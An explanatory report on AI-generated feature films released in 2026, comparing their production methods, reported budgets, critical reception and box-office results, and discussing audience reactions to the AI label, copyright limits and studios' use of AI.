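Several teams finished AI films of an hour or more in 2026, so the method behind a clip like *Apex* can also produce a full-length film. The teams reported budgets of $2,000 to $2 million for fully generated films. But nobody came close to finishing a feature in a day, and reviewers generally liked the spectacle more than the dialogue, the acting or the plot.

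### What gets harder as a film gets longer

A feature takes the same production steps as a short clip but has many more shots to generate, choose and join. Higgsfield's *Hell Grind* has 253 shots in its first 25 minutes, according to Screen Daily, an average of about six seconds each. At that rate, the whole 95-minute film would have about 960 shots, compared with perhaps 36 in *Apex*.

More shots mean more mistakes. Suppose one finished shot in a hundred contains an error that viewers notice. A 36-shot clip would then have about a 70% chance of containing no errors, while a 960-shot film would contain nine or ten on average. Viewers forgive some errors, and conventional films have them too, but the makers of a feature have to be far more careful with each shot for the film to look as clean as a good trailer.

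Keeping characters consistent also gets harder. A trailer's heroine appears for a few seconds at a time, but in a feature she may be in hundreds of shots, seen from every side and in every mood, and by the end the audience knows her face and voice well enough to notice small changes. TechNode describes such changes as a common result of joining short clips into a long film. Alex Mashrabov, Higgsfield's chief executive, told Screen Daily that working on scenes with several characters felt like playing "a slot machine", and that some shots still took hundreds of attempts before everyone was in the right place and the action made sense.

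Because the generator retains nothing from earlier shots, the prompts for a feature can become very long. Those for *Hell Grind* averaged 3,000 words, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The A.V. Club. A feature screenplay is roughly 20,000 words, so seven of these prompts are about as long as a whole script. Much of the text in the prompts was presumably repeated from shot to shot, including reminders that objects should obey gravity.

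Acting suffers most from the generator's lack of memory. One striking expression is enough for a trailer, but in a long scene a character has to respond to what somebody has just said or done, in a way that fits everything they have been through. A human actor who has read the script can work much of this out. With a generator, somebody has to think of each reaction, describe it and reject the versions that don't work. Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) uses the term "prompt fatigue" for one result, in which a man in Higgsfield's second feature is violently beaten but seems barely affected.

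A trailer also needs little plot. It can jump from one impressive image to the next, and the audience will assume the full film explains how they are connected. In a feature, somebody has to write that explanation and make it interesting, and better video doesn't make the writing easier.

Filmmakers can choose stories that avoid some of these problems. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film that opened in Los Angeles on 4 December, consists of vignettes within a frame story, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). Most of its characters presumably don't have to stay consistent for the whole film. Ash Koosha's *Dreams of Violets* has little dialogue and is structured more like a dream than a conventional story.

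Long productions also risk having their tools change or disappear before the film is finished, a problem that a one-day project avoids. The team making the animated feature *Critterz* was using OpenAI's Sora when OpenAI announced that it was shutting the generator down. Nik Kleverov, the director, said in Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI killed the tool behind this AI film* (2026) that OpenAI kept access open for his team, but that it made little sense to continue with a tool that would lose support within months. The team started rebuilding the film with other generators and had to test what each one's pictures looked like.

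### The fully generated features

*Hell Grind* is the best documented of these films. It follows four street thieves whose failed heist opens a portal to the underworld. Higgsfield told Screen Daily that 15 directors, cinematographers and editors, most of them in Almaty, Kazakhstan, made it for under $500,000. The company's press release, which The Philippine Herald printed as *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, put the compute cost at $400,000 and the time at 14 days. All of these numbers seem to come from Higgsfield, so the many outlets that repeat them don't independently confirm them.

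The press release calls the 14 days a "generation window", which is shorter than the time it took to make the film. Mashrabov said the filmmakers had developed the idea and script over several years. Creative Bloq reported that the project began as a series. It isn't clear whether the team made the first 25 minutes in the same 14 days as the rest.

The footage figures give some reason to doubt that it did. At 15 seconds each, the 16,181 generations for those 25 minutes come to about 67 hours of video, which leaves only 33 of the film's reported 100 hours for the other 70 minutes. The team would have gone from generating about 160 seconds of video for each finished second to about 28. It may have become much better at the job, or many of the early generations may have been shorter than 15 seconds. But the team may also have made the opening earlier, as the first episode of the series, and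 learned from it before the two weeks began.

Two weeks is otherwise plausible. Fifteen people working eight hours a day for 14 days put in 1,680 hours. The earlier estimate for a demanding team making a three-minute clip was 30 to 57 hours, which scales to between 950 and 1,800 hours for 95 minutes. So the labour of generating and editing seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the film's length. This supports the cost-collapse argument, because the work could easily have grown much faster.

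Higgsfield released its second feature, *The Cully Hill Boys*, on 6 August. It is a 110-minute action comedy about struggling East London rappers who steal a boat for a music video and find it full of cash. Semafor reported that it took four weeks and cost $2 million, half of which went on AI tokens, and that some of the characters are licensed likenesses of celebrities. Daily Maverick (2026) named the human scriptwriter as Timothy Planagan, who had worked in independent film and had been trying to sell the screenplay for years. As with *Hell Grind*, the reported production time clearly doesn't include the writing.

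*Dreams of Violets*, a far smaller production, is a 74-minute drama about five strangers caught in the Iranian government's crackdown on protesters in January 2026. Ash Koosha and his brother Pooya founded Fountain 0, the company behind it. The company's announcement, *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026), says that Ash made the film at night over two months while keeping his day job, that Pooya then handled post-production, and that it cost less than $2,000. Prof G Media reported about three months of work, perhaps because it included post-production. The film premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 10 June.

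The $2,000 is hard to reconcile with how these films are usually made. It comes to 45 cents per finished second. At 10 cents per generated second, the lowest price used above for *Apex*, Koosha could have generated only about four and a half seconds for every second he kept, while experienced makers of short films generated 14 or more. He may have had a much cheaper subscription, accepted early attempts, or got better results from software he and his brother had built. Fountain 0 says this software refined the output of existing video models, but it hasn't published enough detail for anyone to judge how much money the software saved.

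Koosha's second film, *Odysseus: The Fall*, was longer and more expensive. It runs for 135 minutes, and he made it largely by himself over three months on a budget in the "mid five figures", according to Fstoppers. He gave Odysseus his own face and used the likenesses of twelve people he knew for other characters. Fountain 0 announced the film three days before Christopher Nolan's $250 million version of *The Odyssey* opened in cinemas.

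The companies have promoted several of these films as the first of their kind, and most of those claims need qualifying. *Hell Grind* was billed as the world's first full-length AI film, but Content Engine's January press release *AI-Generated Feature Films Have Arrived* (2026) shows that *Brainstare*, a feature whose pictures were all generated, was already online. Higgsfield showed *Hell Grind* at a side event in Cannes, not at the Cannes Film Festival, where some headlines said it had premiered. Creative Bloq compared this to a band playing in a Glastonbury pub and claiming to have played "at Glastonbury". Fountain 0's claim that *Dreams of Violets* was the first such film accepted by a major festival is narrower and easier to defend.

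### Films that kept human performers

Other filmmakers generated the pictures but used people for the voices or the acting. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* had the biggest release of these, and CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) called it the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature. Every image is generated, apparently apart from a brief physical appearance by the musician Grimes, but human actors perform all the voices and people made the music. The director, Zack London, said that about 31 people worked on it and the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year.

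If all 31 had worked those hours for the whole year, the film would have taken almost 97,000 hours. Some of them were probably voice actors or part-time workers, but even a quarter of that total would be more than 14 times the labour of the *Hell Grind* fortnight, and would cost $1.8 million at $75 an hour. The producers haven't published a budget. London called the AI imagery "a new form of CGI" that allowed his team to show things it couldn't otherwise afford, and said that nobody had just clicked a button.

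CJ ENM's *Apartment*, the horror film with real actors in generated rooms, took much longer to make than its four-day shoot suggests. Chaban (2026), in *Four days, a green screen, and AI*, reports that the team began making still images of the building with Google's Imagen, switched to the newer Nano Banana when it launched, and went back to improve earlier shots when a better version came out. The models tended towards Western architecture and film conventions, so the team also struggled to get a building that viewers in Seoul would recognise. Jung Chang-ik, who leads CJ ENM's AI studio, drew storyboard sketches to get the framing he wanted.

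*Critterz* is more expensive and still unfinished. Its makers planned to make it for $30 million in about nine months, instead of the typical three years, according to TechRadar's *This new OpenAI-backed movie has a budget of just $30 million*. They hired human voice actors, used original artwork and had a script from the writers of *Paddington in Peru*. After OpenAI withdrew Sora, they had only pieces of the film to show at Cannes in May. Kleverov said some early shots had needed 1,000 generations and further effects work, but his team now usually got a good shot within five or ten attempts if it had prepared a strong starting image.

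Doug Liman's $70 million Bitcoin film, *Killing Satoshi*, also belongs in this group. *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie* (Zemler, 2026) lists Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot and Pete Davidson in the cast. Chuck Russell, who directed *The Mask*, has started a company that will likewise combine live actors with generated settings. He told Screen Daily that using "our actors and our artists" with AI was "the holy grail".

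The films with larger budgets in 2026 therefore generally kept human voices or performances. Directors may have done this to reassure audiences or cinemas as much as to improve the acting. Edward Saatchi, the producer of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, said he was telling sceptical cinema owners that the film was "human-made". Still, most filmmakers who could afford actors hired them, which is some evidence that they didn't consider generated performances good enough.

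### What reviewers liked and disliked

Critics mostly agreed that AI can now keep a character recognisable for the length of a feature. Barlow (2026), in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks*, thought *Hell Grind* had largely proved this, and noted that films at an AI festival a year earlier lasted about five minutes. Barlow, TechRadar's senior AI editor, saw the film in London as Higgsfield's guest, but the review is critical enough to take seriously.

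Barlow found the fights entertaining, though none of the film looked real. The dialogue was much worse. One character says "Cool!" when about to die, which broke Barlow's immersion. The cast also looked like mixtures of famous actors, and Barlow kept getting distracted trying to work out which ones.

Other reactions to *Hell Grind* were mixed or hostile. TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film ‘Hell Grind’ Wants to Teach You* reported that people criticised the nonsensical plot but the visuals impressed some audiences. World of Reel, writing about the first 20 minutes, disliked even the action and compared the film to a technical demonstration and an extended video game. Bleasdale, in *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*, judged it from the trailer, so the piece is better evidence of how some critics feel about AI films in general than of this film's quality. He does report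 that a colleague who sat through the screening thought the film was bad, but better than Nicolas Winding Refn's latest.

Russell gave the warmest praise, saying it was the first time he had found AI characters charming. He had no creative role in the film, but he isn't a neutral judge because his new company has a partnership with Higgsfield.

*The Cully Hill Boys* had a better script than *Hell Grind*. Semafor considered the writing its strongest point, but also noticed an unrealistic, over-polished sheen and some obviously generated images. A good screenwriter can evidently fix the dialogue in an AI film while the performances remain weak.

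Probably the most encouraging response to *Dreams of Violets* came from a Prof G Media writer who expected to dislike it. The writer went to Tribeca prepared for melting faces and extra fingers, but was impressed by the lighting, the detail on the buildings and the expressive faces. During an execution scene, a woman in the next seat gasped, and the writer realised their own jaw was clenched. The faults became clearer as the film went on. Lips often didn't match the words, some backgrounds were out of focus, and there were so many close-ups that they seemed intended to hide errors. The story felt disjointed and rushed.

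Koosha had more money and a few more months of technical progress for *Odysseus: The Fall*, but people liked it much less. Fstoppers collected the first complaints, which were about stilted dialogue and lifeless faces, when only a teaser was out. After the release, gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026) summarised a review that found the film well short of basic cinematic standards. The comparison with Nolan probably hurt its reception. *Odysseus* is also nearly twice as long as *Dreams of Violets*, and its makers could not rely on the audience knowing that the events on screen had recently happened to real people.

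*Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened only a few days ago, to mixed reviews according to *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026). A wide release is due on 22 January 2027, which will soon bring many more opinions from paying viewers with no connection to its makers.

### Cost per finished minute

The table shows each film's reported budget divided by its length. It uses $50,000 for the "mid five figures" reported for *Odysseus* and an assumed 90 minutes for *Critterz*, which has no final running time.

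| Film | Length | People and time | Reported cost | Cost per finished minute | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreams of Violets* | 74 minutes | Two brothers, two to three months | Under $2,000 | $27 | Moving in places, disjointed |
| *Odysseus: The Fall* | 135 minutes | Mostly one person, three months | Mid five figures | About $370 | Poor |
| *Hell Grind* | 95 minutes | 15 people, 14 days | Under $500,000 | About $5,300 | Good action, weak dialogue and plot |
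| *The Cully Hill Boys* | 110 minutes | Four weeks, team size unknown | $2 million | About $18,200 | Good writing, uneven performances |
| *Critterz* | Unfinished | Nine months planned | $30 million | About $333,000 | Not yet released |
| *Apartment* | 60 minutes | Four-day shoot, longer overall | Not published | Unknown | No independent verdict |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | Not published | About 31 people, one year | Not published | Unknown | Mixed |

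The costs vary so widely partly because the makers counted different things. The $2,000 for *Dreams of Violets* leaves out wages. The earlier estimate of $39,000 for Koosha's time assumed he worked full-time for three months. Even if he worked only four hours a night for 60 nights, his time would add $18,000 at the same hourly rate and raise the cost to about $270 a minute. Including his brother's work and the time they spent developing their own software would raise it further.

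The budget for *Hell Grind* may well include some wages. Compute took $400,000, which left almost $100,000, or about $60 for each of the 1,680 hours of work in the fortnight. But the budget is unlikely to include a proper fee for several years of work on the script, or the cost of developing the two Higgsfield models that the team used along with Seedance 2.0.

It is also unclear what the $400,000 represents. Higgsfield owns the platform and was both the supplier and the customer. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* interprets the budget as what the generations cost "or would cost" on Higgsfield. If the company used retail prices, it may have spent less than it reported. If it used internal costs, another filmmaker might have to pay more for the same footage.

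Higgsfield sells video generation, and *Hell Grind* advertised what customers could do with it, so the company had a reason to make the film even if it sold no tickets. ByteDance's cloud business hosted the premiere to promote Seedance. A company that makes a film to advertise its own product can treat some of the work as marketing and leave it out of the budget. It also benefits from a high estimate of what the film would otherwise have cost. Mashrabov estimated about $50 million, a hundred times the reported budget, and his estimate has no more independent support than the Dor Brothers' $200 million.

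CJ ENM has not published a budget for *Apartment*. Google Cloud says it cost a fraction of what a comparable production normally would, but doesn't say what fraction.

Part of the range reflects real differences in spending. Some makers generate far more footage than others, or footage of higher quality. Some also pay for human performers, professional writers and licensed faces, which a person working alone in a London flat doesn't have to do. The Chinese AI film *Sanxingdui: Future Past* cost $1.5 million, according to *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (Loynds, 2026), so Higgsfield's $2 million wasn't unusual for a company trying to make something more polished.

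Higgsfield and Koosha both spent more per minute on their second film than on their first, even though the tools were improving. Higgsfield's cost per minute rose about 3.5-fold, and Koosha's almost 14-fold. Higgsfield's compute cost roughly doubled to $9,100 a minute, while its total spending on everything else rose from about $100,000 to $1 million. Two filmmakers are too few to establish a trend, and a more ambitious film costs more. But the increase fits the studio executive's remark to McKinsey that filmmakers put savings on visual effects into a better-looking film.

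AI features are still cheap by Hollywood standards. At the rate of *The Cully Hill Boys*, a two-hour film would cost about $2.2 million, or roughly 1% of a $200 million budget. Fountain 0 goes further in its announcement and says its techniques could bring the cost of such blockbusters "down to close to zero". *Dreams of Violets* doesn't support that, since it is a 74-minute drama with sparse dialogue, close-ups and visible errors. The company itself compared it with an independent film costing $2 million or more.

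### No full-length *Apex*

The Dor Brothers don't appear to have released a full-length *Apex*, or any other feature, between February and early December 2026. The June television interview with Yonatan Dor that StreamingMeme summarised was still about the original clip. In a talk reported by CTech, Calcalist's English-language site, Omer Shiby had listed the studio's specialities as music videos, commercials and short films, and added "in the future, full-length films".

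The studio could probably make a full-length film if it accepted the quality of the other films released this year. Its three-person team finished the 15-minute *The Good Guy* in just under a week, so at the same pace it would need about six weeks for 90 minutes. Money shouldn't be an obstacle either. Dor said he would refuse $3 million for a 90-minute AI film, but that is about $33,000 a minute, nearly twice what Higgsfield spent per minute on *The Cully Hill Boys*.

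Dor had said he was waiting for better technology and wanted a well-known cast for his first feature. Higgsfield has since shown that a studio can license famous faces for an AI film, but an actor may reasonably want to see a convincing AI performance before agreeing. The Dor Brothers may also be working on a feature they haven't announced.

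## Whether cheap AI films can earn what expensive films earn

The premise that audiences will pay as readily for a cheap AI film as for an expensive film has the least support so far. The first fully AI-generated film on general release in Chinese cinemas earned less than a fifth of its cost at the box office. AI video attracts enormous audiences on phones, but people pay little or nothing to watch it there. In 2026 the big studios used AI to save money on parts of their films but kept making expensive ones.

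### *Sanxingdui: Future Past*

On 23 October 2026, the Chinese company Bona Film Group released *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, in which an archaeologist must use symbols on ancient bronzes to save a future world enslaved by AI. *China’s First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office* (Lang, 2026) reports that, according to Bona, the film cost more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) and took nearly 100 people over two years. If they had all worked on it full-time, the budget would come to about $7,500 per person per year, before computing costs. Many of them probably worked on it only briefly, or the budget leaves out some salaries.

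Caixin's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China’s First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026) reported in April that *Sanxingdui* was the first fully AI-generated feature licensed for public screening in China. Another, *The Reunion Journey*, had already had a test screening in Beijing in December 2025, according to CGTN's *China's first fully AI-generated animated film hits the big screen* (2025).

The film was widely shown, with more than 10,000 screenings on its first day, but few people went to see it. Over its first three days it filled 1.1% of seats and averaged 1.1 viewers per screening, according to figures from the ticketing platform Maoyan cited in *国内AI龙标电影《三星堆：未来往事》遇冷 3天票房115万* (秋白, 2026). It took 1.15 million yuan in that time, and tickets cost about 30 yuan, so roughly 38,000 people saw it. Loynds noted that when a reporter from the news agency AFP went to see it, there were four people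 in the room.

The film had earned about $180,000 by Monday 26 October. A week later the total was $253,000, according to Lang's *China’s First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days* (2026), and the most optimistic forecast was a final total of about $460,000. That forecast now looks too high, since the latest total, in TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026), is about 1.8 million yuan ($270,000) after three weeks.

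Bona will receive much less than that, because cinemas keep a large share of the ticket price. Even if the company received half, which is a generous estimate, it would have recovered only about 9% of a 10 million yuan budget. Some reports put the cost at "tens of millions" of yuan, which would make the loss larger. The difference may come from translation, since the Chinese word for ten million can also loosely mean larger sums.

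A bad year for Chinese cinemas could be part of the explanation. TechSpot reported that box office revenue over the first ten months was down 30% on 2025. That drop is too small to explain, on its own, a film playing to one person at a time.

Viewers complained about the story. *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office* (Chen, 2026) quotes one who said the film had a heavy "AI flavor" and a scattered, fragmented plot. Reactions on social media were mixed, and one user liked the freedom that such a low cost gives storytellers. The weak plot probably hurt word of mouth, but it doesn't explain the low turnout on the first day, when most people couldn't yet have heard about it.

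Bona's chief operating officer, Jiang Defu, defended the film as an experiment. "We are the first to try it," he said in an interview quoted in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026). The filmmakers also said they wanted to establish a working method for AI features and believe they have. Bona has a second AI science fiction feature in production and a film based on mythology in development. Its share price rose by the daily limit after the company announced the release date, then fell about 10% on the Monday after the film opened.

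### *Niu Lai*, the "$200" hit

Two months earlier, *Niu Lai*, an 86-minute animated film that reportedly cost about $200, had become a hit in China. In it, a calf dreams that his mother sacrifices herself to save their herd from disaster. Xin Yumeng, 34, who had studied landscape design, made the film with his mother, Sun Lifang, who works for a state-owned company. Neither had trained in film.

Xin used no AI. He began in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and told a local radio station that he had made everything by hand (ifeng, 2026, *《牛来》导演：用的二手设备，母亲完成谱曲，曾多次有放弃念头*). He animated the film in SketchUp, a program that landscape designers use to model gardens and buildings (BB姬, 2026, *烂出风采的《牛来》已经冲出亚洲，走向世界了*). His second-hand computer equipment kept failing, and some finished scenes turned out to be unusable. Sun wrote the screenplay, composed the music and sang the closing song, and she and Xin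 did the voices. The work took about five years, including the official review.

Nobody seems to know exactly what *Niu Lai* cost. BB姬 says about 100 yuan, or $15. ThePrint's *How ‘disaster’ film Niu Lai became a hit in China* (2026) gives 1,000 to 1,600 yuan, which it converts to between $47 and $200, though at the current exchange rate that is about $150 to $240. The Indian magazine The Week (2026) says $1,000. All of these figures leave out five years of two people's time, just as the $2,000 budget for *Dreams of Violets* left out Koosha's time.

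*Niu Lai* began even worse than *Sanxingdui*. It took 342 yuan on its opening day. After ten days it had taken about 7,700 yuan from 236 viewers, and only four cinemas were still showing it. Then clips of its stiff, crude animation spread online, and people went to see whether the whole film was like that. There were hardly any official posters, so cinema staff drew their own. By late October the film had taken 64.29 million yuan (nearly $10 million), about 36 times as much as *Sanxingdui*.

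Some viewers who liked the film explicitly contrasted it with AI. One quoted by ThePrint thought AI could never imitate its charm, and another joked that the director "wouldn't even use AI to fool us a little". Lang thought its "eccentric humanness" gave people something they wanted to experience together. But Lang warned against drawing a general rule from either film, since many people bought tickets out of mockery or curiosity. A second film this bad would probably not do as well.

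### *The Odyssey*

Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* had a production budget of $250 million and took $264 million in its opening weekend in July 2026, his biggest worldwide opening. Of that, $124.5 million came from the United States and Canada and $139.6 million from other countries (Coyle, 2026).

Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘He’s an analog man in a digital AI world’*, wrote that the film had cleared its budget in three days, a common comparison that counts the full ticket price as the studio's money. If cinemas kept about half, Universal's share of the opening weekend was around $130 million, and the studio also had to pay for marketing. The film became very profitable soon afterwards. By 20 August it had taken $1.35 billion worldwide, according to Screen Daily, so Universal's share would have been roughly $675 million.

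Paul Dergarabedian, a box office analyst, told Osmonbekov that audiences value Nolan's handmade style, including his use of 70mm film and effects made in front of the camera. Nolan is an outspoken critic of AI "slop", and some fans crossed oceans to see the film in one of the 41 cinemas showing it on 70mm film. This is fairly good evidence that people will go to a lot of trouble for a Nolan film, but weaker evidence of how many chose it because he avoids AI, since they were also paying for famous actors, a huge screen and a director they already trusted. Dergarabedian also said that viewers rarely name the director as their reason for buying a ticket, and that Nolan is one of the few exceptions.

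AI filmmakers used the same story that year. Koosha's *Odysseus: The Fall* got a poor reception, and so did the first seven-minute instalment of an *Odyssey* series made with Grok Imagine, the video generator from Elon Musk's xAI. Anyone can adapt Homer's poem, so story rights gave Nolan no advantage. A good part of his advantage was his reputation, which took more than twenty years to build and which a producer with a video generator can't copy.

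### Comparing the three films

All three films played in Chinese cinemas within a few months of one another. *The Odyssey* had earned 457 million yuan (about $68 million) in China by late August, according to *Chinese 'worst' movie 'Niu Lai' becomes a unlikely global hit* (Li, 2026).

| Film | Reported cost | Takings in China | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | $1.5 million | $270,000 after three weeks | Every image |
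| *Niu Lai* | $15 to $1,000 | Nearly $10 million by late October | None |
| *The Odyssey* | $250 million | About $68 million by late August | None reported |

The most expensive film in the table took the most money, but the cheapest came second, so the table doesn't show a simple link between budget and takings. A large budget doesn't guarantee large takings either. *Asura*, a Chinese fantasy full of visual effects, cost $113 million and took just over $7.3 million before its producers pulled it from cinemas on its opening weekend, according to DW's *China's most expensive film 'Asura' flops* (2018).

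Three films also can't show how much AI itself puts people off. They differ in their stories, directors, marketing and luck, and reporters picked them out because their results were so extreme. Reporters rarely cover the hundreds of cheap films made without AI that sell almost no tickets. Comparing ticket sales for many similar films, made with and without AI, would help show whether *Sanxingdui* did badly because it used AI or because it was a cheap science fiction film without stars.

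*Sanxingdui* shows that a wide release and the novelty of AI aren't enough to fill seats. *Niu Lai* shows that an audience will sometimes forgive terrible visuals, which should encourage filmmakers with little money. But it also suggests that poor visuals aren't the main problem with most cheap films, and better visuals are the main thing a video generator offers.

Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that he wasn't convinced people would watch an AI film in a cinema unless it could match *Avatar* or *Ne Zha 2*. His view allows that a much better AI film could do well. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* goes on wide release in January and will be a useful test in a different market.

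### Where AI video has found an audience

Cheap AI video has already replaced much of the conventional production for phones. Microdramas are series with very short episodes that people watch on social media and similar apps. Ganglani cites a Caixin report that more than 120,000 of them came out in China in the first quarter of 2026, and that AI generated over 95% of them, compared with almost none a year earlier. Making one can now cost as little as $3,000. The remaining series, however, may well account for a larger share of viewing than of releases.

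Bona's film *Sanxingdui* grew out of an AI series that had nearly 200 million views on short-video platforms, according to 秋白. If the ticket price stayed at 30 yuan throughout the film's run, only about 60,000 people could have bought one. Michael Berry, a professor at the University of California, suggested to reporters that Chinese audiences see AI video as cheap entertainment for their phones and don't want to pay for it on a night out.

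At Towson's estimate of $1.50 to $4 per thousand views, 200 million views would bring in between $300,000 and $800,000, though Chinese advertising rates may be quite different. The series could have earned more than the film did in cinemas, and it was presumably cheaper to make.

Television makers have also looked to advertising for money. At the end of 2024 TCL showed the first five short AI films for TCL+, its free streaming service, which is funded by targeted advertising. The technology news site 404 Media attended the premiere and reported that the plan relied partly on data suggesting that the service's viewers were too lazy to change the channel. Such viewers may well accept a cheap film in place of an expensive one.

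But this money is small next to what a successful blockbuster earns. Even at $4 per thousand views, a video would need 66 billion views to match what *The Odyssey* earned in its first weekend. Someone who makes a film for $3,000 needs far less, so cheap AI video can be a good business at a smaller scale without replacing the films that studios spend $200 million on.

### What the label "AI" does to viewers

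A fairer test of whether AI puts people off is to show two groups the same work and tell only one of them that AI made it. In 2023 Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues did this with still pictures. They showed about 150 people AI-generated images, each labelled at random as made by a person or by AI. Participants gave lower ratings to the images labelled as AI. The difference was larger for how profound and valuable an image seemed than for how beautiful it was or how much people liked it.

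C. Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar found a similar penalty the same year in six experiments with 2,965 people. The penalty appeared even when participants said they couldn't tell AI art from human art.

These experiments make it more likely that the AI label put some viewers off *Sanxingdui*, but they don't show how many, because the participants gave ratings and didn't buy cinema tickets. The label might matter less for a film than for a single picture, because a film also has a story, characters and often a cast to interest people. It might also matter more, if people go to films partly to watch other people act.

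Prof G Media doubted that audiences would reject AI on principle, because they often can't recognize it. It cited a 2024 study in which people correctly identified AI video only about 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Generators have improved a lot since then. This is a good argument about a few AI shots in an ordinary film, but it doesn't apply to a film like *Sanxingdui*, whose producers advertised it as AI-generated and could hardly have hidden it.

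If the label does lower what people will pay, filmmakers have a reason to keep quiet about how they use AI. Ben Affleck said he had used AI for "lots of things" in *Animals*, his Netflix thriller released in October, but was a little hesitant to say what they were. He said films are supposed to preserve an illusion of reality. People mocked the film online for its use of AI anyway, according to Loynds.

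### What copyright protects

Copyright affects what a film is worth because the copyright owner earns money by controlling who can show the film, make a sequel or sell toys based on it. The makers of *Niu Lai* have lost some of this money even though they did everything by hand. Li reported that merchants were selling plush toys of its characters, and BB姬 mentioned pirated screenings abroad that charged for admission. The makers of a fully AI-generated film could find it even harder to stop such sales and screenings, at least in the United States.

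American copyright protects only what a human has created. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

That ruling didn't settle what happens when a person directs the machine, as the makers of AI films do. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, even long and detailed ones, don't give a person enough control over current generators to make them the author of the output. Generating a shot many times and choosing the best one doesn't change this.

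People keep the copyright in what they contribute themselves. In a film, that would include a script written by a person, recorded voices, music composed by a person, and creative changes to the generated pictures. It can also include the selection and arrangement of the clips. If an artist gives the generator a drawing that is still recognisable in the result, the artist's copyright covers that part too.

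So an AI film can have some copyright protection. Someone who copied the whole of *Apex* would probably infringe the rights in its editing and in any script. But a rival might well be free to use one generated shot of a collapsing building in another film.

This matters most for characters. A studio that built a series around one of the digital heroes Manney predicted would want to be the only company selling toys of her. If a generator designed her face and costume from a prompt, the studio might have no copyright in her appearance. It could reduce the risk by having an artist draw her first, which costs very little compared with a film. Trademark law could also protect her name and logo. A careful studio can therefore manage the problem, but it is a disadvantage for someone who makes everything from prompts and hopes to own a valuable franchise.

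### What studios did with AI in 2026

According to Osmonbekov, Netflix made the biggest commitment, spending up to $600 million on Affleck's AI filmmaking company and telling shareholders that it had used AI on about 300 titles in 2026. Using AI halved the cost of visual effects on some scenes.

If effects take a quarter of a $200 million budget, halving the cost of every effects scene would save $25 million. Netflix, however, reported the saving only for some scenes. Even at $25 million a film, recovering the full $600 million would take 24 such films.

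Amazon's ambitions are closer to the February forecast. Albert Cheng, who runs the AI studio at Amazon MGM, said the company could make five films for what it typically spends on one. Taken literally, that is a saving of 80% per film, so a $200 million film would cost $40 million. But Cheng was describing what Amazon could do and gave no finished film as an example. He also expected the company to make more films with the same money, so its total spending would not necessarily fall.

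Disney's best-known AI project, an agreement with OpenAI, ended before it produced anything. Fans were going to use Sora to make short videos featuring any of more than 200 Disney characters, and Disney+ would have shown a selection of them. In March 2026, about three months after the announcement, OpenAI shut Sora down and Disney dropped its planned $1 billion investment. 404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* cites this as proof that audiences don't want AI video.

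The failure of one product is weak evidence for that. Disney subscribers never got to watch the videos, and the plan was for fans to make short clips, which wouldn't have made Disney's own films any cheaper. Disney was also still interested in the idea, since it made a similar agreement with TikTok in August.

The same article argues that Paramount's merger with Warner Bros. Discovery involves so much debt that the finances make sense only if AI drastically reduces the cost of blockbusters. The publication is very critical of AI, but if it is right, one of the largest studios now depends on something like the February forecast coming true.

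### Budgets and jobs

Budgets for big films had been falling before *Apex*. Prof G Media reports that the average budget of each year's ten highest-grossing films, adjusted for inflation, reached $272 million in 2022 and has dropped sharply since. Video generators were still useless for professional work when the decline began, so AI can't have started it. The average can also fall simply because a few cheaper films make the top ten.

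Studios had plenty of other reasons to cut spending. Cinemas never fully recovered from the pandemic, the 2023 strikes interrupted production, and most streaming services lost money for years until their investors demanded savings. Disney has been reducing its content budget since 2023, and Paramount cut its budget by 7% in 2025. Netflix's output of original films is at its lowest in eight years.

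Studios also cut costs in a simpler way, by shooting films abroad. According to Prof G Media, a cinematographer who costs $30,000 a week in Hollywood may cost as little as $2,000 in Hungary. Australia, Canada and Britain refund 25 to 30% of what a production spends there. A $200 million film that spent its whole budget in one of those countries would get back $50 million to $60 million, at least twice what it would save by halving the cost of all its effects.

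No studio reported savings in 2026 close to a drop from hundreds of millions of dollars to almost nothing. The nearest case is still Doug Liman's $70 million *Killing Satoshi*, where the saving depends on the producers' own estimate. Studios have also kept approving very expensive films. TechSpot has reported a $200 million budget for a film of the video game *Elden Ring*, said to be its studio's biggest bet ever. But most big films released in 2026 had their budgets set before Seedance 2.0 existed, because such films take years to plan and shoot. If AI is going to reduce these budgets a lot, the first clear signs should come in films that studios approve from now on.

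AI might affect jobs sooner than budgets, because a studio can stop hiring effects artists long before it finishes a cheaper film. Employment in American film and video production is lower than it was ten years ago, and Los Angeles had 19,694 shoot days in 2025, about half as many as in 2019 and the fewest on record apart from 2020. But most of the decline came before AI generators were good enough to replace anybody on a large production, and these numbers reflect work for everyone from electricians to caterers, not just effects artists.

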